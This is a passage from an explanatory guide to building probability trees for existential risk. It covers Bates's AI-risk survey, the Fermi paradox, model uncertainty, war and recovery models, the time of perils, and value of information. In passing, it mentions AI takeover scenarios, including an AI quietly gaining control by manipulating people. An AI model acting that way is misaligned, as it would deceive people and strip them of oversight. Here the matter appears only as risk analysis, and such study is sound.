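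The simplest repair is to put "mild or severe?" at the start of the tree and give each world its own numbers. A simulation can draw the world first and then draw every other value from that world's numbers. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) makes a related point about "linear" models that treat AI safety as a series of protective layers. It argues that someone with no reason to favour any answer should give doom a higher probability than first seems right, because of how the layers relate to each other.

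### The Fermi paradox

A puzzle in astronomy made the lopsided spread well known. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars in the galaxy, we see no sign of other civilisations. Astronomers often use the Drake equation to estimate how many there should be. It multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of habitable planets with life, and astronomers usually enter a single number for each.

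*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows the effect of carrying uncertainty through, using nine invented factors that could each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting each factor to 0.1 gives one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When the factors were drawn at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies accounted for most of it.

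They then did the same with real estimates, picking a published value for each factor at random and multiplying the values. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, yet there was a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. With their own, wider ranges, the chance rose to 52%, mostly because nobody knows how easily life begins. They treated the factors as independent, but tested two possible links and found they made only a modest difference.

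So an empty sky shouldn't surprise us much. This conclusion depends on the spread of the estimate, because the mean doesn't show how often the number of civilisations would be close to zero.

### Bates's low-risk worlds

Alex Bates applied this method to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). Bates, a health economist, wrote the essay for a contest that the grantmaker Future Fund held to test its own views. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and said that a figure of 3%, for example, would greatly change its priorities.

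Bates searched online forums for models with explicit steps and probabilities, and found eleven: Carlsmith's six-stage tree and ten reviews of it. The contest asked a slightly different question, so Bates assumed that someone invents AGI, added a stage to exclude deliberate misuse, and surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. These were the average answers:

| Stage, given the stages above | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
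|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI much harder to build | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
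| **Overall risk, asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts, making each one by picking a person at random for each of the six questions and multiplying the six answers. The geometric mean of these forecasts was 1.6%. About half were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, with a small chance that we live in one where it is terrifying.

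The cause is the same as in the table of nine values. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and the product stays there even if the final answer is 100%.

Bates checked the result in several ways. With only the self-described experts, or with adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35–40% of the forecasts were below 3%. Merging some stages to leave four made extremely low forecasts rarer but barely changed the geometric mean. Removing the most extreme answers, as a reader suggested, made a bigger difference, raising the geometric mean to about 7%.

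Mixing different people's answers also removes any correlation between the answers each person gave, and Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the discussion that followed, Bates kept each person's six answers together. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to 17.3%. People who were pessimistic about one stage tended to be pessimistic about others, as in the mild and severe worlds, so mixing their answers lowered the arithmetic mean by almost half.

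### Which average to use

The 1.6% and the 9.6% come from the same 5,000 forecasts. Critics objected that anyone betting, or choosing an action by its expected value, needs the arithmetic mean.

The mild and severe worlds show why. Their failure rates, 0.02 and 0.38, have an arithmetic mean of 0.20 and a geometric mean of √(0.02 × 0.38) = 0.087. (Bates took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 0.10 here.) Suppose a bookmaker sells one ticket on each of 1,000 technologies like D, half of them in mild worlds and half in severe ones, and each ticket pays a dollar if the safeguards fail. The safeguards will fail for about 10 technologies in the mild worlds and 190 in the severe ones, so the bookmaker will pay out about $200. At 8.7 cents a ticket, sales bring in $87, and the bookmaker would have to charge 20 cents to break even.

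One reader showed the same problem in the essay's own results. In 7.6% of the artificial forecasts, the risk was above 35%. If the shares of forecasts are the chances of living in worlds with those risks, the worlds above 35% alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7%, which is more than the supposed total of 1.6%.

Bates first replied that the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default for pooling forecasts. That is reasonable for people's real opinions, but the artificial forecasts are mixtures that nobody holds. Nearly everyone in the survey put the overall risk above 1.6%, and pooling their direct answers with the geometric mean of odds gives 23%. Bates later conceded that there might be no principled reason to prefer the geometric mean here.

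The other reply was that any average can mislead. People have slightly fewer than two legs on average, but a shop should still stock trousers with two. Bates also imagined a house with either a 1% or a 50% chance of catching fire each year, depending on which electrician wired it. The owner should do little in the first case and rewire or sell in the second, so the owner has good reason to find out which electrician it was.

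This is a good reason to show the whole spread, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure. An owner who has to buy insurance before finding out still needs the arithmetic mean. The survey also can't show that such an electrician exists, because respondents may differ due to a fact that researchers could discover, or just because they have different habits of guessing.

The precedent from astronomy doesn't help either. A wider spread in the number of civilisations raises the chance of an empty galaxy, because that chance depends on how often the number is very low. But the chance of catastrophe is an average over the possible worlds, so a wider spread alone doesn't change it.

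### A model with ranges and competing definitions

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's tree in Analytica, a program that displays models as diagrams. Users can enter their own probabilities for the six stages or select those of Carlsmith's reviewers. The model can then give each stage a distribution as wide as the reviewers' disagreement. With the reviewers' figures, half of the resulting distribution lies below 1% and a tenth lies above 15%.

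The team also started from Carlsmith's original 5% and gradually widened the distributions. The median fell to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. They called the apparent drop in risk an illusion and pointed out that it reverses if the tree instead lists six things that must all go right for survival. Wider distributions then lower the median chance of survival, so the same uncertainty makes the risk look higher.

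Users can also weigh the six stages against "outside view" arguments, which compare AI with broader classes of cases. Two examples are that past predictions of catastrophe have often been wrong and that a more intelligent species tends to displace a less intelligent one. The weights are guesses, but other people can see and change them.

Distributions can't settle what the stages mean. At a workshop on the model, participants distinguished three kinds of advanced AI that forecasters often treat as interchangeable:

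- Transformative AI, which people define by its effects on the world, such as very rapid economic growth.
- AGI, which they define by performance on a wide range of tests.
- Carlsmith's APS systems, which they define by planning and by skills useful for gaining power.

Researchers disagree about whether AGI or APS systems will come first. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by some date and APS systems have a 50% chance. Entering "50–90%" in the tree would treat the probabilities of two different events as a range for one event, and the midpoint of 70% would be wrong for both. It would be better to run the tree once for each definition and report both results.

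The workshop also found that Carlsmith's fourth stage, a trillion dollars of damage, doesn't fit every scenario. An AI might take control quietly, by manipulating people or gaining resources legally, without first causing that much visible damage. Widening the range on that stage wouldn't help, because such a path skips it.

### When the tree itself is wrong

A skipped stage is an example of model uncertainty, the chance that the tree's structure or reasoning is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report can only give the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. By the law of total probability, the overall probability is that figure multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound, plus the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens.

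Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. That adds 1 in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the report's figure, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

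Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds: a bad theory, a bad model or a mistake in the calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Simple mistakes are also common. One check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and transcription.

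Particle colliders are the main test case. One analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, would produce planet-destroying "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The argument needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. Two researchers found a flaw after the collider had run for five years. The original argument treated Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only observe a planet that has survived. The corrected risk was less than one in a trillion, so correcting a flaw doesn't always raise the estimate.

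*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to the Large Hadron Collider, where a physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. It suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment contains an error, and concludes that this chance accounts for most of the upper bound on the risk. The risk would reach that bound only if every flawed assessment led to disaster.

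Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own method and find that, even with a 90% chance that the method is wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in ten million.

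The effect is much smaller when the original estimate isn't tiny. Someone who trusts the example tree at 80%, and thinks the risk is 15% if the tree is wrong, gets:

P(X) = 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.048 + 0.030 = 0.078

The estimate rises from 6% to 7.8%, which is well within the tree's other uncertainties. It could also have fallen, as it does in the first column of results here:

| Trust in the tree | Risk if wrong: 2% | 15% | 50% |
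|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 5.2% | 7.8% | 14.8% |
| 50% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 28.0% |

### Where the 15% could come from

The hardest number to justify is the risk if the tree is wrong. Ord and colleagues say that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" what this number should be. Someone building a rough tree has a few options, none very good.

One is to list specific ways the tree might be wrong and recalculate. Linking the safeguards to the severity of the catastrophe raised the example tree's total to 9.6%. Tripling the chance of catastrophe from other causes, and allowing for it even when D arrives and the safeguards hold, raised it to about 10%. Making both changes gives:

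0.5 × 0.172 + 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.14

That is close to 15%, but it covers only flaws the builder has already thought of. A builder who is confident these flaws are real should fix the tree and not count them again as model uncertainty.

Another option is an estimate that doesn't use the tree, such as a direct judgment made before drawing it or a figure based on similar past cases. Someone else's tree can also help, but only if that person built it independently. If two trees each have a 20% chance of being wrong and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. If one uses the other's stages, the chance could be close to 20%. All eleven models in Bates's search used Carlsmith's stages, so even close agreement among them would have been little evidence that those stages were right.

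If the builder can't choose between a fallback of 2% and one of 50%, it is more honest to report the whole row of results, 5.2% to 14.8% at 80% trust, than to pick a 15% fallback because it looks moderate. The level of trust also affects where more work would help. At 50% trust, the 15% fallback contributes 7.5 of the 10.5 percentage points, so finding a better fallback would help more than refining the branches.

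## Continuing the tree past the catastrophe

A nuclear war that killed half of humanity might or might not be an existential catastrophe, depending on what happened to the survivors. They might rebuild within a few centuries or never, and a rebuilt world could be better or worse than this one. A tree that stops at the war has no separate branches for these futures. The example tree combines them all in one number, the 50% chance that catastrophe follows once the safeguards fail.

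### From great-power war to failed recovery

In 2022 the researcher Stephen Clare built a model of how conflict between the United States, China, India and Russia could lead to existential catastrophe. In one path, war leads to a nuclear exchange and then a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail.

The chance of a war has the most data behind it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a later profile by Clare, great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years. That is 2% a year, which makes the chance of no such war between 1945 and 2022 0.98⁷⁷, or 21%. So the long peace could be luck, or nuclear weapons and trade may have made war less likely. Before counting the 77 years of peace as evidence, Clare put 65% on a constant risk and 35% on a lasting fall in risk. Accounting for the peace reversed those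 weights, and combining the two hypotheses gave a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2100. Starting with 80% on constant risk would have given 55%, and starting with 40% would have given 35%.

For the later steps, Luisa Rodriguez has studied whether a collapse of civilisation would lead directly to extinction, and whether survivors would rebuild. By collapse she means that nearly all of the world's industrial food, water, power and government systems fail for more than six months. The table joins her work to Clare's, with invented figures to fill the gaps:

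| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power war before 2100 | 45% | Count of past wars, plus judgment |
| Large nuclear exchange | 30% | Invented |
| Severe nuclear winter | 5% | Disputed climate models |
| Worldwide collapse | 50% | Invented |
| Nobody survives | 1% | Invented, to stand for "very unlikely" |
| If some do, they never rebuild | 3% | Argument from one past case |

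The first four steps multiply to 0.34%. After a collapse, the chance of a permanent loss is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03, or about 4%, so the whole path has a probability of about 0.013%, or 1 in 7,500.

Only the first row is based on counts of similar events. People have also counted nuclear near misses, but they disagree about how near those were. Clare lowered an existing estimate of 11% to 5% because the research behind the original figure is controversial. The estimates below that row are based on argument.

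### Whether anyone survives

Rodriguez thought extinction within about a generation was "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity died and the climate and infrastructure stayed intact, "very unlikely" if 90% died in something like a nuclear winter, and "fairly unlikely" if 99.99% died, which would leave 800,000 people. She guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

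Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and all of them would have to die out. If each of n groups has a probability q of dying out, and their fates are independent, then:

P(extinction) = qⁿ

Suppose 8 million people survive and every group has a 99% chance of dying out:

| Groups | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|
| 800 groups of 10,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 45% |
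| 8 groups of 1 million | 92% |

Rodriguez doesn't believe the lower rows, because a group of a million people would be very unlikely to lose everyone. A more serious doubt is whether the groups' chances of survival are independent. If there were a 5% chance of a winter long enough to starve every group, the probability of extinction would be at least 5%, which is 150 times the 1 in 3,000 in the top row. Rodriguez accepts that links between groups make her calculations too optimistic. She replies that it is hard to think of a disaster that would hit the whole planet equally, and that parts of the Southern Hemisphere might still be able to farm through a nuclear winter.

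Rodriguez's historical evidence is mixed. Humans lived without industry for hundreds of thousands of years, and at least a billion people today are subsistence farmers. But the more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted for millennia, because the men didn't know how to live there. Rodriguez reports spending 5 to 10 hours on whether people could get through the first years without modern food, water and power, so her answer is preliminary.

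### Whether the survivors rebuild

In a draft from 2019–2020, Rodriguez put the chance of rebuilding an industrial civilisation at 97% to 99.99%. She treated recovery as a race against natural extinction from causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Her figures fit a simple formula, in which E is the average wait for a natural extinction and R is the average time it takes to rebuild:

P(recovery) = E / (E + R)

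With E at 870,000 years and R at 30,000, recovery has a 97% chance. With E at 14,000 years, it has a 32% chance. Her own table shows how much depends on these two inputs:

| Time to rebuild | Natural extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year | 1 in 870,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the first time (300,000 years) | 4.5% | 74% |
| Farming returns quickly, industry takes as long as before | 58% | 99% |
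| Pessimistic guess (1,000–33,000 years) | 32–93% | 97–99.9% |
| Best guess (100–3,700 years) | 81–99% | 99.6–99.99% |

Her headline range comes from the bottom two rows of the right-hand column. The left-hand column is pessimistic because it uses 1 in 14,000, an upper bound that researchers estimated from how long *Homo sapiens* has survived. The true rate is probably much lower.

The estimate of the time to rebuild is harder to defend. Farming began independently in several places, which suggests it would begin again. But there has been only one industrial revolution, and one case can't show whether such revolutions are normal or a fluke. Rodriguez guessed that another would come about 10,000 years after farming began, then assumed that leftover tools, books and institutions would speed this up by a factor of 3 to 90. She thought surviving institutions and values might speed it up by a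 factor of 5 to 10, a view she called very speculative.

When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong. She now thought permanent stagnation "somewhat" more likely, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. She gave no new figure, and the change affects her view of recovery, not her work on extinction. If the chance of never rebuilding were 20% (an invented number), the probability of the path from war to permanent loss would rise from 1 in 7,500 to about 1 in 1,400.

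### Weapons that don't exist yet

Even that is a small part of Clare's total. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from great-power conflict before 2100 at 1% to 2%, and over 99% of it came from weapons that nobody has invented. He thought it more likely than not that militaries would develop some transformative new weapon, and estimated what would follow:

| | If there is a war | If there isn't |
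|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the weapon | 30–70% | 5–30% |
| Existential catastrophe follows | 0.5–25% | 0.1–15% |

With 50% for the invention and the middle of each range, the chance of catastrophe is 3.2% with a war and 0.7% without one. With Clare's original 35% for war, the total is 1.5%. On his numbers, abolishing great-power war would only roughly halve the risk, because countries might build and use such weapons anyway.

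The 0.5–25% range matters most but has the least evidence behind it, because there is no weapon to study. Several academics Clare consulted disliked the whole model. They pointed out that new weapons also affect how tense relations are, so the arrows should run both ways, and that the diagram leaves out rogue states.

Another approach ignores weapons and extrapolates from death tolls. The sizes of past wars roughly follow a power law, so huge wars are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller calculated that a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the countries fighting it as the First World War, according to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University. Clare extended the same curve to 8 billion deaths and got a rough estimate of just under 1% for the chance of an extinction-level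 war this century. *How bad could a war get?* (Clare and Martin, 2022) revisits that estimate.

The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so extending the curve to extinction means going more than thirty times beyond the worst case in the data. The curve also doesn't account for geography. As a war grows, the survivors are increasingly the people who are hardest to reach, such as farmers in remote parts of Australia. Clare's later range for 80,000 Hours, 0.05% to 2% for an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century, better reflects what is known.

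### Collapsing more than once

Recovery only brings people back to the point where the previous civilisation failed. They would again have nuclear weapons, or something worse, and could collapse again. The long-run outcome depends on whether any civilisation in the series ever reaches lasting safety.

A tree can't loop back on itself, so a builder can use a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each to the others. Suppose a civilisation with modern weapons has a 50% chance of reaching lasting safety, a 20% chance of permanent loss and a 30% chance of collapse, and 90% of collapses end in recovery. These numbers are invented. The chance S of eventually reaching safety is then:

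S = 0.5 + (0.3 × 0.9 × S)

which gives S = 0.5 / 0.73, or 68%. Just after a collapse it is 0.9 × 68%, or 62%. A collapse is therefore about a tenth as bad as extinction, which takes the chance to zero.

That assumes every civilisation has the same prospects. Later ones might lack easily mined coal and phosphate, but they would have scrap metal and libraries, and might be more careful with dangerous technology. If each later civilisation has only a 20% chance of reaching safety and a 60% chance of collapsing, the chance of eventually reaching safety falls to 62% today and 39% after a collapse. A collapse is then more than a third as bad as extinction, even though the chance of recovering from it is still 90%. Rodriguez's 97% would settle only one of the questions here, and no one has ever seen a global civilisation rebuild.

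### Risk that repeats every century

A tree that covers one century can be repeated for later centuries. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. At 20% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If the risk is 20% in the first century and 0.1% in each later one, the chance of surviving ten is 0.8 × 0.999⁹, or 79%.

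The gap is far bigger over the very long run:

| Risk per century | Centuries humanity can expect to survive | Extra centuries from halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every time | 4 | 0.5 |
| 20% now, 0.1% afterwards | 800 | 100 |

Halving this century's risk saves the same number of people now in both cases. But in the top row, the people it saves face another 20% risk next century, and another the century after that.

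In the top row, where the risk is constant and each century is worth the same, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f centuries, however high or low the risk is. Eliminating this century's risk completely would be worth one century. With a higher risk, there is more to remove but a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

### The time of perils

The bottom row of that table is an example of the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level if humanity survives the current period. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) identifies this hypothesis as a way to defend the enormous value that many writers place on reducing existential risk. He argues that without it, they have usually overstated that value by ignoring the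 other risks humanity would still face.

One of his examples is a proposed $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut biological risk by 1% of its current level. The proposal's estimate is based on a future with 10¹⁶ years of human life (10 billion people for a million years). If biological extinction has a 0.5% chance per century, the programme would save 0.005 × 0.01 × 10¹⁶ life-years, at 50 cents each.

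Thorstad adds the other risks and assumes that the programme works only for this century. A life-year then costs $1,000 if the total risk is 20% per century and $50 if it is 1%. The same calculation with the time of perils figures (20% now and 0.1% later) gives $5. He compares such costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities, so whether the programme is more cost-effective than they are depends on the risk in later centuries.

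Defenders of the hypothesis usually reply that humanity might settle other planets, so that no single disaster could reach everyone, or build AI that keeps the peace. These measures would have to work extremely well. A war or an engineered disease might still spread between planets, and risk has to stay low for a very long time, through inventions no one can foresee.

A better reply is that nobody knows what the long-run risk is. Someone who gives the time of perils only a 10% chance, and otherwise expects a 20% risk per century forever, would value halving this century's risk at 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 10 centuries. Almost all of that value comes from the time of perils hypothesis, which they think is probably false. For that hypothesis to contribute only half a century, they would have to give it a probability of 0.5%, which seems hard to justify given how little anyone knows about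 the year 3000. But this reply makes the answer depend on a small probability that no evidence can establish precisely, and some people will reasonably refuse to spend $250 billion on that basis.

### Rethink Priorities' model

Arvo Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, built a more flexible version of these calculations. It works in years, and both the risk and the value of each year can change:

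value of the future = sum over all years of (chance of surviving to that year × value of that year)

An action's value is this total with the action minus the total without it. In his worked example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, which adds up to 20%, and 0.01% a year after that. The future can last at most 10,000 years. An action that halves the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now. This is roughly the risk removed, about 0.56 percentage points, multiplied by the expected length of the future, about 5,100 years.

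He ran 20 scenarios. These are nine of them, for an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years, measured in years of today's world:

| | Value stays constant | Value grows in proportion to time | Value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.3 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 55,000 |
| Two periods of peril | 0.007 | 0.7 | 44,000 |

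Cubic growth is meant to represent people spreading through space. The same action is worth about four hours in the top left corner and 55,000 years in the right-hand column. Adding a second dangerous period later lowers the value by only about a fifth, so the hypothesis can still hold with one more crisis. How fast value grows matters much more, but probability trees hardly ever include it.

Critics noticed that the low-risk period is still quite dangerous. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, a civilisation has about a 4 in 10⁴⁴ chance of lasting a million years. A lower annual risk in that period would make the values in the time of perils rows much larger. Muñoz Morán also gives no value to anything after an extinction, and never lets the value of a year fall below zero.

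### Putting values on the endings

Survival isn't always a good outcome. Clare included a path in which the winner of a great-power war uses surveillance and AI to impose a permanent tyranny. He gave a 1% chance to a global totalitarian takeover after a war and a 1% chance that it would become permanent, or 1 in 10,000 overall. Both figures are guesses, and raising each to 10% would raise the overall chance to 1 in 100. The path also complicates advice about preventing war. For example, British and American rearmament in the 1930s may have made war more likely, but it also made Hitler less likely to win one.

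To compare such endings, a builder needs a scale, for example with extinction at 0 and a very good future at 100. The builder can score futures in between by comparing them with gambles. Someone who scores a mediocre future at 60 should consider it exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the very good future and a 40% chance of extinction. Anything worse than extinction gets a negative score. Multiplying each ending's score by its probability and adding the results gives the expected value of the whole tree.

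Suppose two people, Carla and Dan, agree on every probability in an extended version of the example tree, where the 6% chance of catastrophe is half extinction and half tyranny:

| Ending | Probability | Carla's score | Dan's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting tyranny | 3% | 5 | −50 |
| Mediocre but safe future | 44% | 60 | 20 |
| Very good future | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected value** | | **77** | **57** |

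Carla and Dan expect exactly the same events, but Carla puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 6% and Dan puts it at 50%. Carla thinks only extinction and tyranny would destroy most of the future's value, while Dan thinks a permanently mediocre future would also do so. No evidence about weapons or AI could settle their dispute. Asking each of them for the chance that humans are alive in 500 years, and then for the chance that those humans are free, would quickly show that they agree about what will happen and disagree about how much value a mediocre future would lose.

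Scores also matter after a recovery. If survivors have a 97% chance of rebuilding, but the rebuilt world's future is worth 10% less than the old one's, the expected value is 0.97 × 0.9, or about 87% of what it was. Of the 13 points lost, 3 come from the chance of never rebuilding, and a tree that ends at "recovered" would leave out the other 10, which come from the rebuilt world's lower value.

### Whether the future is good at all

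Dan and Carla both think the future is worth having on average. Nicholas Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, argues that we may have no idea whether it is. Estimates of how much value extinction would destroy usually assume that people will otherwise have good lives for millions or billions of years, and they often leave out animals and other beings whose suffering might count. Yet economic forecasts become unreliable within about ten years, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance after five years.

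Suppose the long-run future will be worth either +100 or −100. If it has a 60% chance of being good, its expected value is 20, and preventing extinction protects that value. At 50% the good and bad futures cancel out, and at 45% the expected value is −10. Kruus finds that if we have no idea whether the future's value is positive or negative, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than some global health charities. If we are only partly ignorant, the comparison depends heavily on how many people the future is likely to contain.

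The forecasting record doesn't quite justify claiming complete ignorance. Tetlock's experts failed to predict particular events, but it is easier to predict that people will usually try to make their own lives better. Kruus also gives evidence on the other side, including longer lives, fewer child deaths and growing moral concern for outsiders. Still, a few centuries of improvement is weak evidence about the next million years. Anyone who gives a 60% chance of a good future would struggle to explain why it isn't 52%, which would cut the expected value from 20 to 4.

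This uncertainty weakens the case for ensuring humanity survives much more than the case for improving the future if it does. If humanity survives, raising the chance of a good future by one percentage point adds 2 points of expected value, whether the chance started at 40%, 50% or 60%. Someone who doubts that the future's expected value is positive therefore has more reason to work on the branches that lead to lasting tyranny than on those that lead to extinction, setting aside the strong reason to prevent extinction because it would kill everyone now alive.

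## Finding the branches that matter most

A tree's total is often less useful than knowing which of its numbers affects the total most and which future event would be most informative about the outcome. The tree's builder can then see where a bad guess would cause the largest error, and everyone else can see which event to watch for.

### Which number moves the total

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time and recalculating. In the example tree, doubling the chance that safeguards fail once D has arrived, from 0.2 to 0.4, gives:

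P(X) = (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) + 0.01 = 0.11

The total rises from 6% to 11%. Doubling the chance of catastrophe after a failure has the same effect. Doubling the chance that D arrives makes its arrival certain and raises the total to 10%, while doubling the chance of catastrophe from another cause raises it to only 7%. Software such as the AI Safety Camp tool can run this test on every input.

Doubling is a crude test, because a builder may be nearly sure of one number and know almost nothing about another. It also can't test the zero in the tree, since twice zero is still zero. A better test moves each input across its plausible range. The range for safeguards below is the builder's 5% to 50%, and the others are invented:

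| Input | Range | P(X) at the low end | P(X) at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail, given D | 5–50% | 2.3% | 13.5% |
| Catastrophe follows a failure | 10–90% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Catastrophe although safeguards hold | 0–5% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| D arrives | 40–60% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Catastrophe from another cause, without D | 1–4% | 5.5% | 7.0% |

The arrival of D looked important in the doubling test, but it hardly matters if the builder is confident that its probability is between 40% and 60%.

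Changing one input at a time doesn't show how inputs combine. Raising the first to 50% adds 7.5 points to the total, and raising the second to 90% adds 4. Doing both gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.01 = 23.5%, a rise of 17.5 points rather than 11.5, because the two numbers multiply. A builder should therefore also change the two or three most important inputs together.

None of this shows whether anyone can improve the guess. For example, the chance that catastrophe follows a safeguard failure strongly affects the total, but people may learn little about it until the safeguards have failed.

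### Which event would teach most

Value of information measures how much the answer to a question is expected to reduce uncertainty about the final outcome. The usual unit is the bit, and the formula for the uncertainty, or entropy, of an outcome with probability p is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For the example tree's 6%, it is 0.327 bits. The value of learning whether the safeguards fail (F) works out as follows:

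1. There is a 10% chance that D arrives and its safeguards fail. P(X) then becomes 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit.
2. There is a 90% chance that this doesn't happen. P(X) then falls to 1.1%, which has an entropy of 0.088 bits.
3. The average entropy afterwards is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.088 = 0.179 bits.
4. The value of information is 0.327 − 0.179 = 0.148 bits.

Learning the outcome itself would provide 0.327 bits of information, the most anyone could gain, and answering this question would provide 45% of that. Bad news would leave people less certain than before, so the gain comes from the 90% of futures in which the news is good and most of the worry goes away. By the same calculation, learning whether D arrives would provide only 7% of the maximum.

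Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody leaks a design for D so simple that anyone could build it, and that P(X) would then be 90%. The leak would multiply the risk by 15, while a safeguard failure multiplies it by about 8. Yet learning whether the leak happens is worth only 0.003 bits, or 1% of the maximum. People will almost certainly learn that it didn't happen, which barely changes the estimate of the risk because only 1.5% of the total risk involves the leak, while five sixths involves a safeguard failure. An emergency plan for the leak would still be sensible.

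The percentage of the maximum also makes different people's answers comparable. Someone who puts a risk at 20% can lose at most 0.72 bits of uncertainty, while someone who puts it at 0.1% can lose at most 0.011 bits.

Economists usually use "value of information" to mean how much better a decision turns out when the decision-maker learns the answer first. Even a question that scores highly in bits has no value in this sense if no answer would change what anybody does.

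### Interviewing experts for better questions

FRI, the forecasting institute, used the entropy measure to look for early signs that AI will cause human extinction. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe interviews with 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk and three of them superforecasters. Each interview took about an hour and followed roughly this script:

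1. **Introduction (5 minutes).** The interviewer explained what a conditional tree is and mentioned a $1,000 prize for producing one of the most informative questions.
2. **Starting point (5–10 minutes).** The expert gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and named the main forces behind the risk.
3. **First node (15–20 minutes).** The expert listed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly raise that probability. The expert then picked the best one, or joined several with "and" or "or", added detail, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened.
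4. **Second and third nodes (10–15 minutes each).** They repeated this for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, following one path of increasingly alarming signs.
5. **Closing questions (5 minutes).** These included whom the expert disagreed with but respected.

The default dates didn't suit people who expected faster progress, so interviewers began letting them choose their own. If someone already thought extinction very likely, the interviewer could ask for reassuring events instead. Experts tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, and the interviewers suspect their own technique encouraged this. They also regretted not asking how likely each event was, because calculating the value of information requires that probability.

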